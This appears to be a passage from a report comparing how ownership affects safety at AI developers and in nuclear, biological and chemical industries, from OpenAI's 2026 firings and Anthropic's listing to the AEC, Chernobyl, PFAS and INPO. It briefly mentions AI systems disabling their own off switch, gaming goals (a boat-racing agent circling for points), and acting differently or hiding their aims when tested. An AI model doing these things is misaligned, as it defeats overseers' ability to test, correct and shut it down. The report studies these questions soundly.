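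Delaying the share sale may also have cost OpenAI little. Estrada reports that the company's annualised revenue grew by 20% between June and July, and Altman said it felt no pressure to list. Postponing a share sale is much cheaper than postponing a model, so the decision is only weak evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of money.

### The firing of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the three people who wrote the letter on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to conduct an independent inquiry. Wang managed programmes on the safety team and had earlier led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute.

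OpenAI said that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that there had been a pattern of misconduct. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and did not connect them with METR or Hugging Face.

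The researchers give a different reason for each dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had needed it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been discussing limits on unmonitorable models with other companies. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

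The two accounts differ largely over whether OpenAI permitted what Korbak and colleagues did. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they shared information with outsiders as part of their work. They say that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents first, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while it was under way. They deny giving The Information, a technology news site, the material for a September article about Astra. OpenAI has published no evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

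Balesni points to corporate interest, but the PBC form probably isn't the cause. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner two and a half years earlier, when it was still a capped-profit company, in a similar dispute over sharing edited material with outsiders. Any developer might dismiss staff who mishandled secrets during a security investigation, and a charity or government laboratory might be even stricter. Embarrassed managers could also punish critics under any owner.

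The three addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory groups. They fear that OpenAI will use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or to limit what outside auditors can see. Altman promised in September that the auditors would get employee-level access. Whether they get it will be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than either side's description of the dismissals.

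### DeepMind under Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up founded in 2010, for a reported £400 million in January 2014. Its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that a separate agreement would give the ethics board control of any human-level AI that DeepMind built. Google never disclosed who sat on the board, and there is no public record of it stopping anything.

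The founders then spent years trying to win back some independence by negotiating for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single company should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind had little to bargain with because it depended on its owner for money. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year.

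The ban on military uses weakened too. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis helped write the announcement. He argued that the world had changed, with more competition for leadership in AI. Google's ownership of DeepMind made the decision possible but doesn't explain its timing, since Google had owned DeepMind for 11 years by then.

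The alignment research had a better record than the governance promises. DeepMind built most of its technical safety team after the sale, so there is hardly any earlier period to compare. In 2017 the team published a set of simple simulated worlds that anyone could use to test whether a program would, for example, disable its own off switch. The team later collected dozens of cases in which AI systems had satisfied a goal as written without doing what its designers intended. In one, a program in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race.

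In April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The merger is useful evidence because DeepMind's owner stayed the same while its job changed to building Gemini, Google's answer to ChatGPT. The stricter publishing rules that former staff described came after the merger. Google, a publicly traded company, had allowed DeepMind much more openness for nine years, until a rival threatened Google's main business.

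Alignment research continued after the merger, and the team kept growing. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large, free set of tools for studying what happens inside one of its smaller models. In April 2025 it published a plan of more than 100 pages for making highly capable AI safe.

Researchers sometimes drop a topic because it isn't working. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give less priority to sparse autoencoders, the method behind Gemma Scope, which breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Simpler methods had done better at the practical task of spotting harmful requests. A count of papers on sparse autoencoders would show a decline that had nothing to do with Google's ownership, the merger or Gemini.

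### xAI's changes of form

Elon Musk incorporated xAI as an ordinary company in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In April he made it a benefit corporation whose purpose, according to the charter quoted by the Future of Life Institute, was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". xAI dropped that status in May 2024, so Nevada law no longer required it to report each year on the benefit it provided. It merged with the social network X in March 2025 and joined SpaceX in February 2026, four months before SpaceX went public.

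Musk was in charge of xAI throughout, so it is a fairly good test of whether legal form matters on its own. The institute's count of safety papers lists none from xAI, even in the years when it was a benefit corporation. Its legal form may have affected something less visible, but there is no sign that it affected published research. This fits the prediction that a PBC behaves like an ordinary company with the same directors.

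The institute's rating of xAI fell after the move into SpaceX, from 1.17 out of 4 in December 2025 to 0.65 in the summer of 2026. But DeepSeek, whose owner didn't change, fell by about the same amount, from 1.02 to 0.47. Stricter marking at the bottom of the table could therefore explain much of xAI's decline. It can't explain everything, since Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 over the same months.

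Some of xAI's problems also came before the SpaceX deal. The company released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025. Around the start of 2026 people used Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. In February former employees told The Verge that xAI had neglected safety before SpaceX took over. A leader who wanted quick releases and few restrictions explains these events better than the change of parent company. The index's evidence ends on 3 June, so the score can't reflect anything SpaceX's public shareholders did.

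### Measures to watch at Anthropic

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic had been a listed company for 16 days, far too short a time to show an effect. Its priorities had already been changing before the listing. In February it dropped its promise to stop training a model that it couldn't control, and in September Coxon resigned. Amodei also called for slower development that month, which suggests a change in the opposite direction.

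The measures in the table would help show whether public shareholders change anything at Anthropic. They cover what the company does, because its statements about its mission will probably stay the same.

| Measure | Where outsiders could find it | Change that would suggest an effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alignment papers with little product use | Published papers, sorted by people who don't know the dates | A larger fall than at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
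| Share of computing power for alignment | Anthropic would have to disclose it | A fall while the total grows |
| Time for safety tests before a release | Reports by outside testers | Shorter tests, especially just before the end of a financial quarter |
| Access for outside evaluators | The evaluators | Less access than Amodei promised in September 2026 |
| Unforced bad news | Reports like Anthropic's revised diagnosis of its 2026 incidents | Fewer such reports, though incidents continue |
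| Safety framework | Successive published versions | Weaker rules without new evidence about the risks |
| The trust's seats on the board | Company filings | Long vacancies, or trustees whose choices others overrule |

Release dates are especially useful because listed companies report their results every three months. A private company has less reason to care whether a model comes out on 28 March or 4 April. If Anthropic's launches begin to cluster just before the end of a quarter, and the tests before those launches are shorter, pressure from the stock market would be a plausible cause. But large customers also tend to sign contracts at the end of a quarter, which could explain the clustering too, so a researcher should check whether the pattern existed before November 2026.

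Anthropic was preparing for its listing for much of 2026, and its managers may have begun to act like the managers of a listed company before the listing itself. A comparison that uses the summer of 2026 as the "before" period could therefore miss the effect altogether. 2024 and 2025 are a safer baseline, though models were much weaker then. For the "after" period, papers that come out in early 2027 will mostly describe work that began before the listing.

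Departures will be hard to interpret. Employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait some months before they can sell their shares. When the wait ends, many of Anthropic's researchers will be rich enough to retire, start a company or work for a charity. Many resignations in 2027 might therefore be weak evidence about the company's priorities, unless alignment researchers leave at a higher rate than product engineers who joined at about the same time.

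Staff numbers may soon be a poor measure. Christiano notes OpenAI's prediction that AI could be capable of fully automating AI research within 18 months. If Anthropic's models do most of its alignment research, the size of the team will matter less than the computing power available for that research, a figure no developer publishes.

OpenAI is the closest comparison while it stays private, because it is also a public benefit corporation with a mission body that appoints directors, and it sells similar products to similar customers. If it goes public in 2027, researchers will have had at most about 13 months to compare the two companies while only one had public shareholders.

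## State and private research in nuclear, biological and chemical technology

The public record of AI developers covers little more than a decade. The record for older hazardous technologies is longer, because governments have opened archives and courts have forced companies to hand over internal documents. It also includes several large state programmes, which are rare in AI.

### An unpublished accident study

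From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), an American government agency, both promoted nuclear power and decided whether each company's reactor was safe enough to run. It also paid for much of the research on reactor accidents, mostly at government-owned laboratories.

In 1957 scientists at one of these laboratories, Brookhaven, studied the worst reactor accident they could not rule out. Their report, WASH-740, estimated up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage, though they thought such an accident extremely unlikely. Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government added $500 million of accident cover to the $60 million that private insurers would offer.

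The act covered only reactors licensed before August 1967, so Congress would soon have to decide whether to extend it. In 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the study. Samuel Walker, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work, describes the results in *Containing the Atom*. Reactors had become much larger, and the new figures were far worse. The estimates included 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage. The Brookhaven team refused to assume that safety equipment would limit the harm, because they thought its benefits were unproven.

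Alarming risk figures would help the opponents of nuclear power, but reassuring ones would suggest that the industry no longer needed government insurance. John Palfrey, one of the Atomic Energy Commission's five commissioners, told his colleagues that they were in effect calling the risk small enough to impose on city dwellers but too large for reactor owners to bear.

The AEC showed drafts to an industry committee, which advised it not to publish the details. In June 1965 the AEC told Congress, in a two-page letter without figures, that a major accident had become less likely but could do more damage than the 1957 study had estimated. One commissioner persuaded a trade journal not to mention the new study. Palfrey, who had wanted to publish it, told a campaigner that no new report existed. Congress extended the act that year. According to the campaign group WISE International, the study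 came out in 1973 after a freedom-of-information request by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC.

Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, objects that the update was never secret, though the AEC refused requests for it. Walker thinks withholding the study did little harm to scientists, because it contained no new method. It did more harm to people who lived near reactors, since the AEC discussed the results with the industry but not with them. The AEC had funded candid research on a reactor catastrophe, then withheld the results largely because they might slow the growth of nuclear power.

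### Research on emergency cooling

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core within about a minute or the fuel may melt. By 1966 experts had realised that melted fuel from the new, larger reactors might also break through the building meant to contain it. Public safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested under the conditions of a major accident.

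The AEC's budget for research on the safety of ordinary reactors nevertheless fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. The White House was holding down spending during the Vietnam War, but the AEC also chose to favour the breeder, a new kind of reactor that would make more fuel than it used. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, controlled the money for both safety research and the breeder.

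Private manufacturers were even less interested. They paid to design and test their own safety systems, but they considered much of the research on improbable accidents unnecessary and thought the AEC should pay for it. This resembles the difference between Project A, which improves a product, and Project B, which mainly protects other people. The state funded more research like Project B than the companies did, but cut it when it wanted the money for a more attractive project.

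In late 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor with a core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. A real core was 12 feet long and had more routes for the water, so the test did not prove that a real system would fail. But the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the computer programs that engineers used to predict how real systems would perform.

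The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept the results from the public and, at first, from Congress. The Washington Post reported them in May 1971. In June the AEC issued interim safety rules before its experts had finished their review. That month it also stopped funding experiments at Oak Ridge, another government laboratory, where fuel rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the limit in the new rules.

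### The hearings of 1972–73

The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the interim rules, and the AEC agreed to hold national hearings. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half, according to the NRC's short history of nuclear regulation. Ford and Kendall (1974), who led the scientists' challenge, noted that the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. The AEC also refused to let the challengers summon witnesses or documents. But when they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, it released most of the internal memos they wanted.

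*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter from a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, gives a detailed account that favours the challengers. Morris Rosen, a senior AEC safety expert, had warned the agency before it issued the rules that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to base licences on it. An Oak Ridge scientist read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho for an AEC contractor, testified that Shaw's office cut passages from reports to avoid questions from the public, not because of technical disagreements. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" but said reports should contain facts and not speculation.

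In the autumn of 1972, while the hearings were still under way, the AEC told its licensing boards to disregard the cooling dispute and proceed with 17 new plants. The final rules of December 1973 lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Henry Kendall had called the proposed changes largely "cosmetic", while the NRC's short history describes the revisions as small but important.

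The AEC had planned to test emergency cooling in a larger reactor with a nuclear core in 1971, but the first such test took place in December 1978. The core cooled faster than the computer programs had predicted. The critics had been right that the AEC lacked evidence for its assurances, though the cooling systems were probably better than they had feared.

### How the AEC treated dissenting scientists

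The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post in January 1972, the month the hearings opened. Haire lost his position after testifying and went to a job in "program development", though officials denied that this was a reprisal. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, could protect staff who had angered Shaw only by transferring them to work outside Shaw's control. Weinberg told the AEC's chairman that his scientists would testify honestly even if they contradicted the interim rules. He lost his post in 1973 and later connected this with his concern about reactor safety.

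A separate dispute concerned the small amounts of radiation that reactors release in normal use. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory, estimated that the permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most radiation experts rejected the estimate, partly because the limit applied at a plant's boundary, so the whole population could not receive that dose.

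Livermore then reassigned 11 of the 12 people on Tamplin's staff. The AEC blamed budget cuts, but Walker concludes the move was retaliation. In June 1971 the AEC proposed new design targets that would in effect cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100. The dissenters' numbers were probably wrong, and AEC staff had begun work on tighter limits before the dispute, but Walker thinks public criticism helped overcome opposition from Congress and industry.

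State employment did not reliably protect any of these scientists. In their disputes, as at OpenAI, managers and researchers disagreed about whether a personnel decision was punishment for speaking out.

### Separating promotion from safety

In 1973 a new AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took research on the safety of ordinary reactors away from Shaw's division, and Shaw soon resigned. The following year Congress split up the AEC. One new agency developed energy technology, and another, the NRC, regulated nuclear safety from January 1975. The split made it harder for promoters of new reactors to overrule the safety staff, though President Nixon had proposed it partly to speed up licensing.

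The split did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Wellock says a large study the AEC had commissioned in 1972 had identified key weaknesses behind the accident. But the study had faults, and the NRC had partly rejected it two months before the meltdown.

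The reactor's private manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, also had a warning before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at one of its reactors in Ohio, and operators there also cut off emergency cooling too soon. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. One of the company's engineers wrote memos urging it to give operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

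### The US Navy's reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's reactor programme from the late 1940s until 1982. Like the AEC, the programme was state-owned and responsible for both developing reactors and judging their safety. It was also more secretive than the AEC's civilian work. Yet the Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident that harmed people's health or the environment.

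Rickover relied mainly on one proven design, the pressurised-water reactor, and built full-scale prototypes on land where crews could train. He personally interviewed officers before admitting them, placed his own representatives in shipyards, and required commanders to report problems directly to him. The AEC's independent safety advisers reviewed naval designs, so the programme had some outside scrutiny despite its secrecy.

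This record comes mostly from the Navy itself. Two American nuclear submarines, Thresher and Scorpion, sank in the 1960s with a total of 228 people aboard. Investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss, though Thresher's reactor probably shut down during the emergency and left the submarine without the power it needed to surface.

Shaw had worked for Rickover before joining the AEC's civilian programme. He applied Rickover's insistence on well-made parts so strictly to the AEC's cooling test reactor that he helped delay the tests. The engineers' training therefore can't fully explain the difference between the two programmes. Rickover was accountable for the reactors his crews ran, whereas Shaw's main goal was a new reactor, and research on the old ones took money from it.

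The Soviet navy was also state-owned, but its safety record was far worse. A cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961 killed eight men within weeks, and an explosion during refuelling killed ten people in 1985.

### Chernobyl's operators and what they were not told

The reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were a type called the RBMK. When cooling water in an RBMK turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up. The control rods, which operators lowered into the core to stop the reaction, could also strengthen it briefly as they entered. Under some conditions, pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore cause a power surge.

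Soviet specialists knew about both problems before the disaster. An accident at a reactor near Leningrad in 1975 had exposed the danger of a sudden surge, and tests in Lithuania in 1983 had revealed the effect of the control rods. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how the designers told other plants about the 1983 finding and promised restrictions but never imposed them.

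After the Leningrad accident, the authorities required operators to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Chernobyl's staff thought this rule was for spreading power evenly through the core. They did not know that breaking it could make the shutdown system dangerous. On 26 April 1986, they let the number fall well below 15 during a test. When they then pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

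Nuclear Engineering International recounts that the chemist Valery Legasov presented the official Soviet account that August, which mainly blamed the operators, and that the international advisers relied on it in their first report. INSAG-7 gave much more weight to the design, though the IAEA says that its advisers stood by the general conclusions of their first report. Engineers modified the remaining RBMKs soon after the disaster, so the delay cannot be explained by ignorance of how to make them safer.

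Babcock & Wilcox had similarly failed to pass on a warning. The Soviet failure lasted longer and had far worse consequences, but in both cases specialists understood a danger that the operators did not, so state ownership can't be the whole explanation. The Soviet Union had a separate nuclear safety regulator from 1983, but it was weak compared with the ministries that built and ran the reactors.

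### Sverdlovsk and Biopreparat

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Workers had removed a clogged air filter and not replaced it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Officials counted 66 deaths and blamed contaminated meat. The true number is unknown, partly because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

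In a treaty that took effect in March 1975, the Soviet Union had promised not to make biological weapons (*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Admitting the cause of the outbreak would have meant admitting that it was breaking the treaty. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, so other governments had suspicions but no right to enter the plant.

Biopreparat, founded in the 1970s, was a supposedly civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines but also did secret weapons research on a large scale. Western governments learned the scale of this research only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of Biopreparat's senior scientists, defected in 1989. After the accident at the military's Sverdlovsk plant, Biopreparat took over some of the plant's work.

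Two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes from the Sverdlovsk victims. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and foreign scientists later showed that most of the victims were in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. Soviet officials had far more information than these outsiders, but they used it to keep the cause secret for 13 years.

### What DuPont and 3M knew about PFAS

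PFAS are a large family of chemicals that manufacturers have used since the 1940s in non-stick pans, stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foam. They break down extremely slowly and build up in people's bodies. Two listed American companies, DuPont and 3M, were among the main producers and did much of the early research on whether PFAS were harmful.

Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, compared internal documents from the PFAS industry with published research. They found that the industry knew by 1970 that one of these chemicals was "highly toxic when inhaled", but the public literature did not establish PFAS toxicity until the late 1990s. They also found that companies suppressed unfavourable results, as the tobacco industry did.

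DuPont and 3M funded research on the hazards of PFAS, and some of it revealed the problem. In 1961 DuPont's toxicologists found that small doses enlarged rats' livers. 3M's researchers found PFAS in fish in the 1970s, and DuPont learned early that it had contaminated drinking water near one of its plants, according to *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*. In 1981 DuPont learned that two of seven babies recently born to women who had worked with one of the chemicals had birth defects. Two cases are too few to prove a cause, but they were a reason to investigate further and tell the workers. DuPont published nothing about them at the time.

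In 1980, 3M published a study of its workers' health that reported no problems related to exposure. An outsider counting papers would have seen a company studying a hazard and finding little to worry about. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* quotes internal documents that describe an industry strategy to "command the science" on PFAS.

In 1976 two academics reported finding compounds that resembled PFAS in blood from American blood banks. But they did not know exactly which chemicals the manufacturers made, and the manufacturers did not help them enough to establish whether the compounds were PFAS.

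Disclosure came mainly through regulation and the courts. In 1998 3M told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that one of its chemicals was in the blood of the general population, and in 2000 the company announced that it would stop making the chemical. A West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying sued DuPont in 1999, and his lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained thousands of the company's internal documents. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the EPA's claims that it had illegally withheld information.

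DuPont also had to pay for independent research when it settled a later lawsuit. About 69,000 people gave blood samples or health information, and a panel of scientists accepted by both sides found probable links to six diseases. DuPont had also funded the research it kept private, but this time the panel controlled the questions and published the answers.

### Why nuclear companies let one another inspect their plants

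American electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit funded by plant operators, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. A panel appointed by President Carter had also called for such a body (Claims Journal, 2010). INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant and compare its practices with the best in the industry.

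Fear of another accident made companies accept this. The public did not distinguish much between companies' reactors, so a careless operator could ruin careful ones. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, refers to this shared danger. In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, Wallace (2011), a former industry executive, counts 100 new plants cancelled after Three Mile Island, although some cancellations also reflected high costs and slower growth in electricity demand.

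Insurance gave plant owners another reason to support INPO. The nuclear power advocate Jack Devanney argues that the Price-Anderson Act had made owners insure one another, since each had to contribute if another had a serious accident. In 1979, however, the law capped each owner's contribution at $5 million per reactor, which was small compared with the cost of a shutdown. Devanney's stronger argument is that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

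INPO also uses embarrassment. At a yearly closed meeting, chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The companies could be this frank partly because most of them sold electricity in separate areas at regulated prices, so helping a neighbour run its reactor well lost them few customers.

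Many of INPO's methods came from the Navy. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, who had commanded the world's first nuclear submarine under Rickover. The company that owned Three Mile Island also brought in a Navy veteran, Philip Clark. The American Nuclear Society's *Looking back at coverage of TMI—Part 2* revisits an article in which Clark wrote that regulation does not diminish an operator's own responsibility for safety.

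Better safety was also good for business. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that a 1998 MIT study found INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. In the funding rule's terms, INPO's inspections had a large product co-benefit, which helps explain why profit-seeking companies kept paying for them.

But peer pressure did not always work alone. INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the management so severely that senior executives left. INPO had much more leverage once a regulator had shown that it would close a plant. William Reilly, who co-chaired the inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, likewise said that any similar body for oil companies should supplement strong federal regulation.

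INPO does not publish its plant inspections, so the public has to trust that it is strict. Every American company with a nuclear plant is a member, but that may soon change. Camacho reports in E&E News that several start-ups are reluctant to join.

### Does ownership explain the outcomes?

The table compares the cases on ownership and three other possible explanations.

| Case | Owner | Secrecy | Did one body both promote and police? | Outside checks | Response to hazards |
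|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | State | Partial | Yes | Weak in 1965, stronger by 1972 | Held back findings, then tightened some rules |
| US Navy reactors | State | High | Yes | Some technical review | Strict training and conservative design |
| RBMK reactors | State | High | Largely | Very weak | Few changes until after Chernobyl |
| Sverdlovsk | State | Extreme | Yes | None that worked | Denied the cause for 13 years |
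| PFAS | Listed companies | High | Companies tested their own products | Weak until the late 1990s | Withheld findings for decades |
| American nuclear plants after 1979 | Mostly private | Inspections confidential | No | Regulator, insurers and other operators | Shared lessons and improved operations |

Ownership is a poor explanation for the differences in safety. State bodies have both the best and the worst safety records in the table, and the private cases also differ greatly. The two most serious accidents at American power reactors in the 1970s were at Three Mile Island, which was privately owned, and at the federal government's Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where a fire in 1975 nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

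Secrecy explains more, but the Navy and INPO both keep a great deal from the public and still have good safety records. Unlike the Soviet authorities and Babcock & Wilcox, they pass warnings quickly to the people who run reactors. Keeping information from operators may therefore harm everyday safety more than keeping it from the public. With PFAS and anthrax, the people in danger were mostly workers and neighbours, who could not protect themselves because nobody had told them of the risk.

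The conflict between promoting a technology and overseeing its safety explains the case of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) well. Milton Shaw, who ran its reactor development, could take money from safety research to fund the breeder reactor, and when he lost that power the research gained a separate director. But Hyman Rickover also held both roles, in the naval reactor programme. A leader who sees accidents as the greatest threat to a programme may police it strictly, though this depends on the person, and a successor may think differently.

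Strong outside checks are the explanation that fits the most cases. The AEC released its memos when it faced a lawsuit, DuPont's documents came out in court, and INPO had more influence when the NRC was ready to close a plant. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* goes further and argues that the American nuclear safety culture began with protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge the experts. The Navy is the main exception, since its outside checks were fairly modest.

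This evidence is biased towards famous disasters and scandals, which are easier to study than dangers that an organisation quietly fixed. It also leaves out hazards that owners have kept hidden. It is also easy to call outside checks "weak" after learning that they failed.

Ownership might still matter indirectly, by affecting which checks are possible. Nobody could sue the Sverdlovsk plant the way a farmer could sue DuPont. A state owner can also classify its research or control its own regulator. But the AEC's critics had courts, newspapers and a freedom-of-information law, which Soviet citizens lacked. The political system around a state laboratory therefore probably matters more than state ownership itself.

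### Where the comparison with AI fails

In the 1970s, engineers knew what a core meltdown was and could design an experiment to test a cooling system. Alignment researchers do not yet agree on how to test whether a very capable model has the aims its developers intended. An AI model might also behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it, which a reactor can't do. Even a fully independent AI regulator could therefore lack a reliable test to require.

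AI development is also faster. A nuclear plant took years to build and then ran for decades, so even a late study could improve it. An AI developer may replace a model within months, before an inquiry like the cooling hearings could finish. The AEC's double role is still relevant, and the American centre that tests AI models has a milder version of it. But an AI agency with the same conflict would have much less time to correct a mistake.

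The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' inspections would be hard to copy in AI because developers compete for the same customers. A developer that showed its methods to a rival's inspectors could lose its technical lead, and a rival's accident might bring it new business. Releasing a model's weights also makes inspection harder, because inspectors can visit every nuclear plant but not everyone who has downloaded a model. AI companies would have stronger reasons to accept inspection if insurers required it or if one company's accident could lead a government to restrict them all.

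PFAS chemicals may be a closer match for everyday harms from AI. The harm was spread over many people, DuPont and 3M had the best data, and outsiders struggled to trace the harm to a product. But PFAS research mostly threatened sales, whereas some alignment research makes an AI model more useful. The two companies' conduct is therefore a better guide to how an AI developer might treat evidence that its product is harmful than to how much it will spend on making the product follow instructions.

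## Statistical studies of ownership in other industries

Statistical studies are less biased towards famous accidents, because they include organisations where nothing went wrong. They can also estimate how much difference an owner makes. Researchers have compared the owners of nuclear reactors, water utilities and technology companies, and the funders of drug trials. Some results favour private owners and others count against them.

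### How a control group works

The difference-in-differences method could help isolate a new owner's effect on an AI developer, and it works the same way for nuclear reactors. The table gives invented numbers of unplanned shutdowns per year for a group of ten reactors that change owners and a control group of ten that do not.

| | Before the sales | After the sales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sold reactors | 10 | 6 | −4 |
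| Ten unsold reactors | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Effect of the sales | | | −2 |

Shutdowns fell by four a year at the sold reactors and by two at the unsold ones, so the estimated effect of the sales is two fewer shutdowns a year. This is correct only if the sold reactors would also have improved by two under their old owners. If they normally had eight shutdowns a year and the ten before the sale were bad luck, the real improvement was two, the same as the control group's, and the sales had no effect. The estimate is too small if operators of the unsold reactors copied the new owners' methods, because the subtraction then removes part of the sales' effect. Copying would be a constant problem in a study of AI developers, which read one another's papers and hire one another's staff.

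### American reactors after a sale

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used this method to study American nuclear reactors. From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition. About half of the country's reactors went from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make more money.

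Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013) contains an earlier version of the study with detailed estimates. That version covers 103 reactors and controls for lasting differences between them and for nationwide changes from year to year. The ranges in the table are calculated from Hausman's standard errors. A range that includes zero means the sales might have made no difference.

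| Measure | Change after a sale | 95% range | Change for the same electricity output | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes, 1988–2009 | −17% | −36% to +6% | −28% | −44% to −9% |
| Fires, 1991–2009 | −46% | −77% to +25% | −54% | −80% to +10% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator, 1996–2009 | −35% | −60% to +6% | −42% | −67% to −1% |

The sold reactors ran more of the time, which gave them more opportunities to go wrong, so their record looks better per unit of electricity. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirms that output rose after the sales.

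Hausman's explanation is that shutdowns became more expensive for the owner. A reactor costs little to run once it is built, so an owner selling power at market prices loses a lot of money each day the reactor is down. A price-regulated utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers. Maintenance that keeps a reactor running also tends to make it safer, so the new owners had a commercial reason to do it.

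The sellers were investor-owned utilities, so the reactors were already privately owned before the sales. The owner and the pricing rules changed at about the same time, and Hausman could not separate their effects. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of making owners pay for failures than about the effect of who the owners are.

Hausman also checked whether the new owners were hiding problems. The regulator can penalise a plant for withholding information or for punishing workers who raise safety concerns. Both violations became less common after the sales, though they were too rare for a firm estimate.

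Enforcement actions had been increasing at the reactors that utilities later sold, so part of the fall after the sales could be a return to normal, as in the invented example. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai re-examined the data on unplanned shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in data and method, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a *Comment* (2019). Whether the sales improved safety is therefore disputed, but neither side found that they made it worse.

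Hausman's study measures safety in operation, so it is relevant to how a developer acts. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) warns that the result depends on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. An owner might also skip repairs at a plant that is about to close, and a developer that is running out of money could have a similar reason to skip safety work. Unlike a reactor that has shut down, an AI model that conceals its aims from testers could keep earning money for years.

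### Government agencies and companies under the same rules

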